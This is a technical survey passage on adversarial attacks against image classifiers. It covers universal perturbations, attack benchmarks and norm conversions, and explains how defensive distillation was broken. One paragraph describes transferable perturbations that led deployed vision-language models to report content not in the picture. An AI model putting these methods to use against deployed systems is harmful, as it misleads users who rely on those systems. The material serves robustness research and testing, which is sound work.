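The shortest perturbation that takes an image to the boundary is at right angles to the boundary there, a direction called the normal. For a linear classifier with two classes, every image has the same normal, which is why FGSM needed only one pattern and its negative to attack the logistic regression on 3s and 7s. A deep network's boundary is curved, so the normals could in principle point in unrelated directions for different images.

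If the normals to the decision boundary near different images pointed in unrelated directions, a universal pattern would be no better than random noise. In d dimensions, a random direction typically has only about 1/√d of its length along any given normal, so random noise must be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation to reach the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put the required length at about 20,000 for most ImageNet images, ten times their ℓ2 budget.

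To see how the normals were related, they computed the normal at many validation images for CaffeNet, scaled each to length 1 and put them all into a matrix. They then computed the matrix's singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions, each accounting for as much as possible of what the earlier ones leave over. The singular values measure how much each direction accounts for. They fell quickly for CaffeNet's normals, whereas they fall slowly for random vectors because no direction accounts for much more than another. Most of the normals therefore lie close to a shared subspace with far fewer dimensions than the space of images.

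The team tested whether this subspace matters by comparing three patterns with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000:

| Pattern | Fooling ratio on CaffeNet |
|---|---|
| Random direction in the whole space | 10% |
| Random direction in the span of the first 100 singular directions | 38% |
| Pattern computed by the algorithm | 85% |

The 38% was measured on images not used to find the subspace, so the shared directions apply to new images too. These shared directions also help explain why a few hundred sample images are enough for a partly successful attack. An attacker only has to find a good direction within the subspace, not learn the boundary around every image.

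The gap between 38% and 85% comes from choosing that direction well instead of at random. The experiment does not show why training produces boundaries with such similar normals. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say only that the subspace is part of the reason universal perturbations exist.

### Gradient ascent over batches of images

Running DeepFool on one image after another is slow. Shafahi and colleagues instead searched directly for the pattern that most increases the network's average loss. Their method is PGD with one perturbation shared by all the images. Each step uses the gradient of the average loss over a new batch of sample images.

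The cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so a single image can dominate the average. Suppose one pattern gives one image out of ten a loss of 100 and the other nine a loss of 0.1, while a second pattern gives all ten a loss of 5. The first has the higher average, 10.1 against 5, but it fools the network on only one image. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap each image's loss at a limit β, usually 9. This lowers the first pattern's average to 0.99 and leaves the second's at 5, so the search selects the second.

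They compared the two methods with an ℓ∞ budget of 10, giving each ten passes over the same 5,000 images.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy and time, DeepFool loop | Accuracy and time, gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v1 (GoogLeNet) | 69.7% | 40.7%, 9,856 s | 19.8%, 482 s |
| VGG-16 | 70.9% | 36.0%, 6,076 s | 22.5%, 953 s |

Gradient ascent was 20 times as fast on the first network and 6 times as fast on the second, and its patterns were much stronger.

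Liu and colleagues found that many of this method's steps cancel out, because gradients vary between batches and the sign function discards their sizes. If one batch gives a pixel a gradient of +0.70 and the next gives −0.01, the two steps cancel, although the first gradient is 70 times as large. Larger batches have steadier gradients, but they tend to produce patterns that fit the sample images and work less well on new ones.

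Their own method, stochastic gradient aggregation, keeps the small batches but delays the sign function:

1. Take a large batch of 250 images and make a temporary copy of the pattern.
2. Draw a small batch from it, typically ten images. Compute the gradient at the temporary pattern, add this gradient to a running total, and move the temporary pattern one step.
3. Repeat step 2, for example 100 times.
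4. Discard the temporary pattern and change the real one by a single step, using the signs of the total.

In the example, the total for the pixel is +0.69, so the pattern brightens it. The trial steps also keep some of the randomness of small batches, which helps the search escape poor local maxima. With 100 trial steps of ten images each, every real step requires four times as many gradients as an ordinary step on the 250 images. The extra computation alone does not explain the improvement, because the attack was markedly weaker when Liu and colleagues kept the temporary pattern instead of adding up the gradients.

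With 10,000 sample images and a budget of 10/255, the method combined with momentum achieved an average fooling ratio of 95.9% over five networks, compared with 82.5% for the 2016 algorithm. The gain was larger with 500 images, where aggregation without momentum achieved 78.6%, compared with 28.7% for the 2016 algorithm.

Transfer to other networks improved less. The pattern computed on VGG-16 fooled that network on 98.4% of images, but GoogLeNet on only 55.8% and ResNet-152 on 49.0%. By 2023, an attacker who had the weights of these older networks could fool them on nearly all images, while an attacker without the weights still failed on about half.

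### Networks that generate patterns

Another approach trains a second network, the generator, to produce the pattern. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (Hayes and Danezis, 2017) and *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) introduced versions of it within a few months of each other.

In the version by Poursaeed and colleagues, the generator turns a fixed image of random noise into a pattern. The program shrinks the pattern if it exceeds the budget, adds it to a batch of photographs and runs the target network on the results. Backpropagation then carries the gradient of the attack's loss through the target network and into the generator. The attack updates the generator's weights instead of adjusting the pattern's pixels directly, and it leaves the target's weights fixed.

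At an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, this raised the fooling ratio on VGG-19 from 84.5% to 94.9%, but on ResNet-152 it reached only 79.5%, compared with 88.5% for the 2016 algorithm. The same generator produced the first effective targeted universal perturbations on ImageNet, which make a network give most images one chosen label. These patterns contained shapes that resembled the target class.

A generator can also learn a family of patterns. Hayes and Danezis feed it new random numbers each time, so each input can produce a different pattern. The generator may, however, learn to ignore the random numbers and always produce the same pattern. *NAG* (2017) counters this with a second term in the loss, as Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues describe in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: A Survey* (2020). This term rewards the generator when two different patterns, added to the same image, produce very different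 internal responses in the target network. *NAG*'s published fooling ratios are averages over 100 patterns.

The table compares white-box fooling ratios at an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255.

| Method | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool loop, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | 78.3% | 77.8% | 84.0% |
| Generator, Poursaeed and colleagues | 83.7% | 80.1% | not reported |
| Generator with diversity term, *NAG* | 77.6% | 83.8% | 87.2% |
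| Gradient aggregation with momentum, Liu and colleagues | 98.4% | 97.7% | 94.0% |

### Patterns computed without training images

Mopuri and colleagues showed that an attacker can do without images from the network's training data. Their method looks for a pattern that produces strong responses throughout the network, on the theory that these will drown out the useful responses to a real image. It feeds the pattern to the network by itself and minimises

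−log(‖l₁(v)‖ · ‖l₂(v)‖ · … · ‖l_K(v)‖)

where lᵢ(v) is the list of outputs at the i-th convolutional layer. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so doubling the response of any layer improves the objective by the same amount. A layer with naturally large outputs cannot dominate the rest.

The pattern's values lie between −10 and +10, while those of a photograph run from 0 to 255, so a pattern that strongly activates the network on its own may have little effect when added to a real image. If the attacker knows the average and range of the training images, the method can add the pattern to random noise with the same average and range during the search. Most of the pattern's values also soon reach the limit of ±10, where clipping cancels further steps. The method then halves every value, which preserves the pattern's shape and lets the search continue.

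The method still uses 1,000 images from an unrelated dataset to decide when to stop. Because its objective involves no labels, it also works on networks that outline objects or estimate distances. Poursaeed and colleagues judged an earlier method of this kind weaker than the 2016 algorithm, so doing without the training images made the attack less effective.

### Vision transformers and CLIP

Most of the results above concern convolutional networks designed between 2012 and 2015. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare the patches with one another, are also vulnerable. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses an evolutionary search and needs no gradients. The search keeps a population of patterns, combines the best, makes random changes and scores each new pattern by how many images it makes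 the network misclassify. After 64 generations, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 81.1% to 58.2% for the transformer ViT-B/16, from 76.1% to 30.9% for ResNet-50 and from 69.8% to 40.6% for GoogLeNet. The search penalises large patterns instead of imposing a fixed ℓ∞ limit, so these figures are not comparable with those at 10/255.

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a more important target, because many larger systems use it to process images. Its image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training makes the embeddings of an image and its caption similar. CLIP can then classify a photo without further training by comparing the photo's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog".

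Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, looked for one pattern that would work on encoders they had not used to compute it. Since an encoder has no fixed set of labels, their attack minimises the similarity between the embeddings of an image with and without the pattern. To make the pattern transfer, they compute it on up to 64 encoders. Using all of them at every step would be slow, so each step uses only the few with the highest value of

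Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

Rᵢ is a running average of the similarity that remains on encoder i, so a high value means the current pattern works badly there. The second term is large for encoders the attack has rarely chosen. Here nᵢ is the number of times the attack has chosen encoder i, and n is the total for all encoders. The attack therefore concentrates on the encoders that are hardest to fool but still occasionally tries the others.

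Huang and colleagues tested the pattern on nine unseen encoders and eight image datasets, with an ℓ∞ budget of 12/255, slightly more than the usual 10/255. They define the success rate as the share of the original accuracy that the attack removes, so a fall in accuracy from 60% to 15% is a success rate of 75%. A fooling ratio instead counts every label change.

| Pattern | Average over eight datasets | ImageNet |
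|---|---|---|
| Data-free method of Mopuri and colleagues, best version | 40.7% | 24.3% |
| Best earlier attack designed for CLIP | 51.6% | 40.4% |
| Huang and colleagues, 1 encoder | 48.4% | 31.2% |
| Huang and colleagues, 16 encoders | 69.2% | 56.0% |
| Huang and colleagues, 64 encoders | 75.6% | 63.4% |

Most of the improvement came from using more encoders, and the selection rule contributed little. With 16 encoders, choosing at random at each step still gave an average of 66.9%, only 2.3 points lower than with the rule. Encoder design also mattered. Patterns computed on convolutional encoders did poorly against transformers, while patterns computed on transformers worked against both.

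Huang and colleagues tested the same pattern on four models from 2023 that combine an image encoder with a language model and answer in sentences. On a standard set of photographs, caption quality scores fell by 64% for BLIP-2, 53% for OpenFlamingo, 30% for LLaVA and 29% for MiniGPT-4. However, MiniGPT-4 lost only 4% of its accuracy on a set of questions about photographs.

### Patterns for data other than images

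A pattern that fools a classifier of loan applications or network traffic can still be detected if it makes a record inconsistent. For example, a simple check will catch a pattern that changes an applicant's debt but not the debt-to-income ratio. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, compute one pattern for each class of record and add a penalty to the objective for every rule that an altered record breaks. They count an attack as successful only if the classifier is wrong and the record still obeys all the rules. On financial, medical, network and industrial data, their success rates were 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points above those of the strongest earlier method, and the computation was at least 45 times as fast.

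A universal pattern can also protect a network from theft. In *LymphNode*, Pei, Liu and Liu (2026) build one into a network's internal layers, where it ruins the output unless the input carries a secret key. The key triggers a second pattern that cancels the first.

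## Success rates, budgets and costs compared

The best-known results for the three attacks are 89.4% for FGSM in 2014, 97.1% for JSMA in 2015 and 93.7% for a universal perturbation in 2016. These percentages measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the attacks.

| | FGSM | JSMA | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and network | MNIST, maxout network | MNIST, LeNet | ImageNet, VGG-F |
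| Limit on the change | 0.25 for each pixel | 112 of the 784 pixels | 10/255 for each value |
| Goal | Any wrong label | One chosen wrong label | Any change of label |
| Percentage of what? | All test images | All pairs of an image and a target | All validation images |

A network that answered at random would mislabel 90% of MNIST digits, about as many as the maxout network did under FGSM. It would give a chosen wrong label only 10% of the time, whereas JSMA produced the chosen label in 97.1% of its attempts. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, random answers would change 99.9% of the labels. JSMA's goal was therefore the hardest of the three, but it could also turn black pixels fully white.

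### Converting between norms

One inequality connects the three norms of a perturbation δ:

‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖∞ · √‖δ‖₀

The Euclidean length of a perturbation is at most its largest change to any value times the square root of the number of changed values. It equals this bound when every changed value moves by the same amount, as in FGSM before clipping.

FGSM at ε = 0.25 changes all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, so the perturbation has a Euclidean length of at most 0.25 × √784 = 7.0. JSMA changed about 32 pixels on average, each by at most 1, for a length of at most √32, or 5.7. A universal perturbation for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With a limit of 10 per value on the 0–255 scale, its length is at most 10 × √150,528, or about 3,880, which is 15.2 on the 0–1 scale.

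| Perturbation (0–1 scale) | Values changed | Largest change | Greatest ℓ2 length | Typical change per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM on MNIST | 784 of 784 | 0.25 | 7.0 | 0.25 |
| JSMA on MNIST | 32 of 784 | 1 | 5.7 | 0.20 |
| Universal on ImageNet | 150,528 of 150,528 | 0.039 | 15.2 | 0.039 |

The last column divides the length by the square root of the number of values in the image, so that images of different sizes can be compared. By this measure the two MNIST attacks are similar, although FGSM spreads its change over the whole image and the saliency-map attack changes only 4% of the pixels. The universal perturbation has the greatest length of the three but the smallest change per value, less than a sixth of FGSM's.

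The lengths are upper limits, and clipping reduces them. Most MNIST pixels are black, so clipping cancels any change that would darken them. If it cancels half of FGSM's changes, the length falls from 7.0 to about 5, which is less than JSMA's 5.7.

The same conversion applies to the two sets of results for universal perturbations. The ℓ∞ limit of 10 allows a length of 3,880, almost twice the ℓ2 limit of 2,000. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put the length of an average ImageNet image at about 50,000, so the two limits allow changes of roughly 8% and 4%. Yet the patterns with the ℓ2 limit had the higher fooling ratio on four of the six networks, probably because an ℓ2 limit allows large changes where they are most effective, while an ℓ∞ limit forces the pattern to spread them out.

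### The attacks on the same networks

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner tested the earlier attacks and their own three attacks on the same networks, using 1,000 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their networks correctly classified 99.5% of MNIST digits and 80% of CIFAR-10 images. For ImageNet, they used a pre-trained Inception v3.

An attack counted as successful if it produced the target label, however large the change. For FGSM and its iterated form, the experiments tried many values of ε on each image and kept the smallest that worked. The success rate therefore measures how often a method can reach the target label at all, and the perturbation size measures how much change it needed. The table gives both for randomly chosen targets.

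| Attack | Size in | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ℓ∞ | 42%, 0.26 | 51%, 0.029 | 2%, 0.064 |
| Iterated gradient sign | ℓ∞ | 100%, 0.19 | 100%, 0.014 | 99%, 0.01 |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ | 100%, 0.16 | 100%, 0.013 | 100%, 0.006 |
| JSMA on logits | Pixels | 100%, 56 | 100%, 58 | Could not run |
| JSMA on softmax outputs | Pixels | 100%, 45 | 100%, 110 | Could not run |
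| Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 | Pixels | 100%, 16 | 100%, 13 | 100%, 410 |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 100%, 1.76 | 100%, 0.33 | 100%, 0.96 |

The perturbation sizes are averaged over successful attempts only, so FGSM's 0.26 on MNIST covers the easiest 42% of cases, while the iterated attack's 0.19 covers all of them. The averages therefore understate the gap between the two attacks.

FGSM can fail even with no limit on ε, because a larger ε only moves the input further along the same straight line, which may never pass through the region with the target label.

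FGSM's success also depended heavily on the target. On MNIST, it succeeded on every image when Carlini and Wagner counted only the easiest of the nine targets, and on none when they counted only the hardest. On ImageNet, it always produced some wrong label with an average ε of 0.004, about one of the 255 steps between black and white, and both of the more elaborate ℓ∞ attacks needed the same amount. But FGSM reached a random target for only 2% of images and never reached the least likely class, which the iterated attack reached 98% of the time. For JSMA on logits, the choice of target affected the number of pixels changed more than the success rate. On MNIST, the attack changed 20 pixels for the easiest target and 180 for the hardest.

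FGSM reached 100% success on ImageNet when Carlini and Wagner chose ε separately for each image. Kurakin and colleagues found error rates of only 63% to 69% on the same kind of network because they used one ε for all images, so the step overshot on some and fell short on others. An attacker who can check the predicted label and try again with a different ε succeeds much more often with a single gradient than the fixed-ε results suggest.

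The Carlini–Wagner attacks needed smaller changes on larger images. Their average ℓ2 perturbation, if spread evenly over every value in an image, would change each value by 16 of the 255 steps on MNIST, 1.5 steps on CIFAR-10 and half a step on ImageNet. The ℓ0 attack changed 2.0%, 1.3% and 0.5% of the pixels respectively. The older attacks did not all benefit from larger images. On ImageNet, FGSM succeeded 2% of the time and JSMA failed to run.

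### The cost of one adversarial image

The next table lists the main results and the computation each required. The most useful unit is the gradient computation, one backward pass through the network, because the count does not depend on the computer used.

| Attack and data | Norm | Budget | Goal | Success | Gradient computations per image | Model needed at attack time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
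| FGSM, MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.25 | Any wrong label | 89.4% | 1 | Yes |
| FGSM, ImageNet | ℓ∞ | No limit, average 0.064 | Random target | 2% | 1 | Yes |
| Iterated gradient sign, ImageNet | ℓ∞ | No limit, average 0.01 | Random target | 99% | 1 per step, for each ε tried | Yes |
| JSMA, MNIST | ℓ0 | 112 pixels | Each wrong label in turn | 97.1% | About 160 | Yes |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ2, MNIST | ℓ2 | No limit, average 1.76 | Random target | 100% | Thousands | Yes |
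| Universal pattern, ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 10/255 | Any change of label | 93.7% | None for a new image | No |

The figure for JSMA is an estimate. Each round needs one row of the Jacobian for each of the ten classes, and computing a row takes about as much computation as one gradient of the loss. JSMA changes two pixels per round, so changing the average of 32 pixels takes 16 rounds, or 160 gradients. An attempt that runs to the limit of 56 rounds takes 560 gradients. The estimate leaves out the search through pairs of pixels, which needs no gradients but made the attack impossible on ImageNet.

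The ℓ2 attack's running time depends on how close the attacker wants to get to the smallest perturbation. Carlini and Wagner ran up to 200,000 steps per image when they compared loss functions. They used 10,000 steps for each value of c, but 1,000 usually brought the optimiser within 5% of its best result. Their ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks took about 10 times as long as the iterated gradient sign method, and 10 to 100 times as long as the other earlier attacks.

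They gave no exact times because some of their programs processed hundreds of images at once and others processed one at a time. Processing images in batches alone made their ℓ2 attack 10 to 100 times faster. No attack needed more than a few minutes per image, so computing time would not stop someone who wanted to alter a single picture.

A universal perturbation takes many gradients to create but none to apply to each image. The gradient-ascent method of Shafahi and colleagues made ten passes over 5,000 images, which is 50,000 gradients. FGSM computes one gradient per image, so the universal perturbation saves computation only if the attacker has more than 50,000 images to perturb.

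An attacker cannot skip this initial work by computing an ordinary perturbation for one image and adding it to others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this on CaffeNet with perturbations from FGSM and DeepFool, scaled to the same ℓ2 length as the universal perturbation. At a length of 2,000, the universal perturbation fooled the network on 85% of images, while the reused ones fooled it on far fewer.

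### Which attack suits which attacker

FGSM suits someone who needs many adversarial examples quickly and will accept any wrong label. An iterated attack is worth the extra steps when the attacker wants a particular wrong label or a tester wants to know how weak a network is. A universal pattern suits an attacker who cannot compute a new perturbation when each input arrives. For example, someone who can tamper with a camera's video feed may not have time to compute a gradient for each frame, but could add the same pattern to every frame.

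Few-pixel attacks suit problems in which the attacker can change only some of the inputs. Many of a malware detector's inputs, for example, describe what the program does, and the attacker cannot change them without breaking the program. The attacker can leave those inputs out of JSMA's search and change the others as much as necessary. An attacker could also apply FGSM to the permitted inputs alone, but FGSM works by adding up many small effects, so it would be weak if only ten inputs could change, each by a small amount.

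JSMA's main weakness, the number of feature pairs it has to compare, also disappears on such data. The four security datasets that Sheatsley and colleagues used, which cover phishing sites, network intrusions and malware, each have 41 to 58 features. With 58 features there are only 1,653 pairs, compared with about 307,000 on MNIST.

Limiting the number of changes does not make an altered file valid, however. Sheatsley and colleagues point out that an altered program or network packet must still obey the rules of its format, keep its harmful function and survive any processing before it reaches the classifier. Attackers in these fields also usually want one particular label, "harmless". A high untargeted success rate on photographs is therefore weak evidence about such attacks.

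### Equal limits on computation

Carlini and Wagner's comparison let each attack run for as long as its design required, whereas *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) limited every attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes in total for each image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. The *AttackBench* comparison, which is summarised in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks, some of them defended. Five of the networks were for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet.

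Some of these attacks look for the smallest perturbation, while others need a perturbation budget set in advance. To compare them, the team ran the second kind repeatedly with different budgets. The program halves the budget after a success and doubles it after a failure until it finds one budget that works and one that does not, then narrows the gap between them. All these runs count towards the 2,000 passes.

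The optimality score then compares each attack with an imaginary best attack, which uses the smallest perturbation that any of the tested attacks found for each image. A plot of accuracy against budget starts at the clean accuracy and falls as the budget grows. A stronger attack makes it fall sooner, which leaves a smaller area under the curve. The score is

(A₀ − A) / (A₀ − A*)

Here A is the area for the attack, A* is the area for the best attack, and A₀ is the area if accuracy never fell. All three areas are measured up to the budget at which the best attack brings accuracy to zero. If A₀ is 0.09, A* is 0.03 and A is 0.045, the attack scores (0.09 − 0.045)/(0.09 − 0.03), or 75%.

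The following scores are for an undefended CIFAR-10 network, with perturbations measured in ℓ2. Auto-PGD uses its designers' own code, and the other attacks all use the Foolbox software library.

| Attack | Optimality | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, adapted to ℓ2 | 45.5% | 20 |
| DeepFool | 67.2% | 80 |
| PGD | 93.6% | 990 |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 | 95.8% | 780 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted version | 98.9% | 536 |

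FGSM needs 20 gradients here because the program repeats it at different budgets. Attacks gain most from the early gradients, and beyond a few hundred, their design matters more than the amount of computation. Even under the ℓ∞ norm, for which it was designed, FGSM averaged 62.9% over the five CIFAR-10 networks, which was among the five lowest scores. The basic iterative method averaged 94.6% and the best version of Auto-PGD 97.6%.

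The software made as much difference as the choice of attack. On the same undefended network, PGD for ℓ2 perturbations scored 96.1%, 93.9%, 93.6%, 78.5% and 51.4% in five libraries. Auto-PGD's fall from 90.9% to 26% occurred with perturbations measured in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. Cinà and colleagues traced the fall to the number of random starting points, which is one in the original program and five in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) version. The extra starts used up the permitted passes before the search had reached small budgets.

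The 26% therefore partly reflects the limit on computation. A tester with no such limit might benefit from five starts. But another default, the loss function, also caused a large gap on ImageNet. The original Auto-PGD program used cross-entropy and scored 39.1% for ℓ∞ perturbations, while another library's version used the logit-ratio loss and scored 97%.

### A ranking of 576 attacks

Sheatsley and colleagues compared designs instead of programs. They split eight well-known attacks into interchangeable parts and built every possible combination:

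- four loss functions, one of which simply passes on a logit;
- three ways of weighting the inputs, taken from JSMA, from DeepFool or omitted;
- three norms;
- a random start or none;
- the Carlini–Wagner change of variables or none;
- four optimisers.

This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 576 attacks, 192 for each norm. Of the 576, 568 were new. The team ranked them on MNIST by the smallest budget that brought accuracy below 1%.

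| Norm | Best combination | Well-known attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 0.10 | JSMA 0.17 (30th) |
| ℓ2 | 0.12 | Carlini–Wagner 0.24 (69th) |
| ℓ∞ | 0.22 | Auto-PGD with logit ratio 0.24 (17th), basic iterative method 0.28 (40th), PGD 0.29 (49th) |

The budgets are fractions of the largest possible change. For ℓ∞, the familiar attacks did almost as well as the best combination, so their ranks make them look worse than they were. JSMA fell further behind, and the team blamed its saliency map, since using DeepFool's weighting or no weighting instead almost always helped. However, unlike the original, their JSMA had no target class and scored pixels one at a time instead of in pairs.

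DeepFool ranked only 136th for ℓ2 because it never brought accuracy below 1%, although it lowered accuracy faster than almost any other attack. Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that reaching near-zero accuracy first is a poor test of an attack. For the rest of the study, they measured each attack over the whole range of budgets, much as AttackBench does, and found that none of the 576 attacks was the best at every budget.

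A ranking of attacks from one setting did not reliably hold in another, so there is no general answer to which attack is strongest. Rankings for different norms differed widely, especially those for ℓ0 and ℓ∞. Rankings on CIFAR-10 did not match those on any of the six other datasets. Training a network to resist attacks could also greatly change the ranking. In one MNIST comparison, the ten best attacks on an ordinary network had a median rank of 445th on a defended one.

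Including computing time in the budget as well hardly affected the ranking of ℓ∞ attacks but considerably changed the ranking of ℓ0 attacks. An attacker's choice of few-pixel attack may therefore depend on how much time is available.

Some popular attack components are less useful than their reputation suggests. The Carlini–Wagner change of variables, which keeps pixels between 0 and 1, made attacks worse in all 86 comparisons where it had a significant effect. Carlini and Wagner's own results had already shown little benefit. With their best loss on MNIST, the average distance was 3.47 with the change of variables and 3.41 with clipping. A random start usually helped, but not in ℓ0 attacks, where it changes many pixels at once and uses up most of the budget before the attack begins.

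### Transfer to unseen models

In all the comparisons so far, the attacker has the network's weights. Attacks that find the smallest perturbations are a poor choice for an attacker who has to rely on transfer. These attacks stop just past the decision boundary of the model they are run on, and another model's boundary will be in a slightly different place. Carlini and Wagner's κ setting addresses this by making the attack continue until the first model is confidently wrong. They recommended using these high-confidence examples to test whether a defence stops transfer.

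In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues found that one-step examples transferred somewhat better than multi-step ones, even though the multi-step attacks were much stronger on the original network. A common explanation is that repeated steps exploit details of one network's loss that other networks do not share. The budget probably matters too, since Crawford and colleagues found that such details explained most successful attacks at a budget of 1/255 but hardly any at 8/255.

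None of the large comparisons above measured how well few-pixel attacks transfer to other networks. AttackBench covers only attackers with full access, and Sheatsley and colleagues left transfer for later work. The way JSMA works suggests that its examples transfer badly. It stops as soon as the label changes, so its examples should lie close to the decision boundary of the network it attacked. An attacker could weaken this effect by continuing to change pixels. Universal patterns fooled networks other than their own on roughly 30% to 75% of images, depending on the pair of networks and on who ran the test.

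Iterated attacks transfer much better when the attacker computes one perturbation against several models at once, because the perturbation then gains little from exploiting a quirk of one model. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, applied ordinary PGD in this way to publicly available image encoders. They tested the altered pictures on six deployed vision-language models, including GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answer questions about pictures. Most tests used the common budget of 8/255. The attacks often led the models to describe something that was not there, with success rates of 22% to 100% depending on the model and the task.

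Causing any wrong answer was again easier than causing one the attacker had chosen. When asked to recognise a well-known person, four of the models failed to name the right person for 84% to 96% of the altered pictures, but named the attacker's choice for only 22% to 54%. Pictures with prominent text were harder to attack, probably because the models could read the words.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately used no new technique, so a more determined attacker could do better. They point out that training a model to refuse harmful requests does not help here, because the model is answering honestly about a picture that differs from the one its user sees.

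## Defences that were broken by attacks designed against them

A defence can stop every existing attack without removing a network's adversarial examples. Researchers discover this with adaptive attacks, which they design with full knowledge of the defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Defensive distillation was among the first of these, and researchers have explained its failure in unusual detail.

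### Defensive distillation

Distillation trains one network on the outputs of another. Its inventors wanted to compress a large network into a smaller one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept both networks the same size and used the method as a defence. It relies on a softmax with an extra constant T, the temperature:

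pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, but 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 at T = 10. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a first network on the usual labels at a high temperature, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record the probabilities. These are the soft labels. An untidy 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
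3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 when the second network is in use.

Papernot and colleagues expected soft labels to keep the network from overfitting its training images. They also showed that raising T, with the logits held fixed, makes the softmax outputs less sensitive to each pixel. They assumed the weights would preserve this low sensitivity after step 4, but noted that this assumption needed more formal analysis.

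The defence was tested with JSMA, which could change up to 112 input values per image. For each dataset, the attack tried to make the network assign each of 100 images to each of the nine wrong classes, for 900 attempts per network.

| Training | JSMA success, MNIST | JSMA success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation, T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distillation, T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
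| Distillation, T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distillation, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The gradients that an attacker would use shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰, which the team took as a sign that the network had become smoother.

### Why the gradients disappeared

Carlini and Wagner found a different cause in 2016. Training with cross-entropy pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1. When the softmax divides every logit by T, the network must make its logits about T times larger to reach that probability. Step 4 then removes the division and leaves the large logits. The sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

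Suppose the correct class leads a rival by 5 in an ordinary network, so the rival's probability is a little under 1%. In the distilled network the lead is 500 and the rival's probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, making the gradient of the loss zero too. The reported reduction of the gradient by a factor of 10³⁰ probably has the same cause, since a lead of 69 is enough to produce it.

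This stopped L-BFGS, which had no gradient to follow. It also stopped the softmax version of JSMA, which Papernot and colleagues had used in their test, because nearly every entry of the Jacobian was zero and no pixel seemed to affect the output.

The logit version of JSMA also failed, even though it bypasses the softmax and its gradients do not vanish. Carlini and Wagner argue that this version has a known flaw, which is that it treats a change in any logit as equally important, and that distillation magnifies it. Small variations in the logits of very unlikely classes become about 100 times larger and can rule out pixels that would help the attacker. Magnification alone cannot explain the failure, because multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies both parts of every pixel pair's score equally and leaves the ranking of the pairs unchanged. Distillation must also have changed how the logits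 vary relative to one another.

An attacker who knows about the defence can restore the gradients by dividing the logits by T before the softmax. With this change, L-BFGS worked again, but FGSM still had little success, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

Their own attacks use the logit margin rather than the softmax output. All three made the network classify every image as its randomly chosen target class, as they had with ordinary networks. The table gives the average size of the perturbations.

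| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Distillation almost doubled the ℓ2 distance on CIFAR-10, to 0.60. But a change of that size, spread evenly over the image, still alters each value by less than three of the 255 steps. On MNIST, Papernot and colleagues had estimated that distillation raised the share of pixels an attacker needed to change from 1.55% to 14.08%, but the newer attack changed only 2.4%.

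Carlini and Wagner also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA succeeded less often at higher temperatures, as in the original paper, but the average distance to the nearest adversarial example found by their ℓ2 attack had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

They broke the defence a second time without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network and raised κ, the margin by which the target class's logit must exceed all others. At κ = 20, nearly all such examples transferred between two ordinary MNIST networks. Transfer to the distilled network required a higher κ, reaching 100% at κ = 40.

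### Three ways of hiding a gradient

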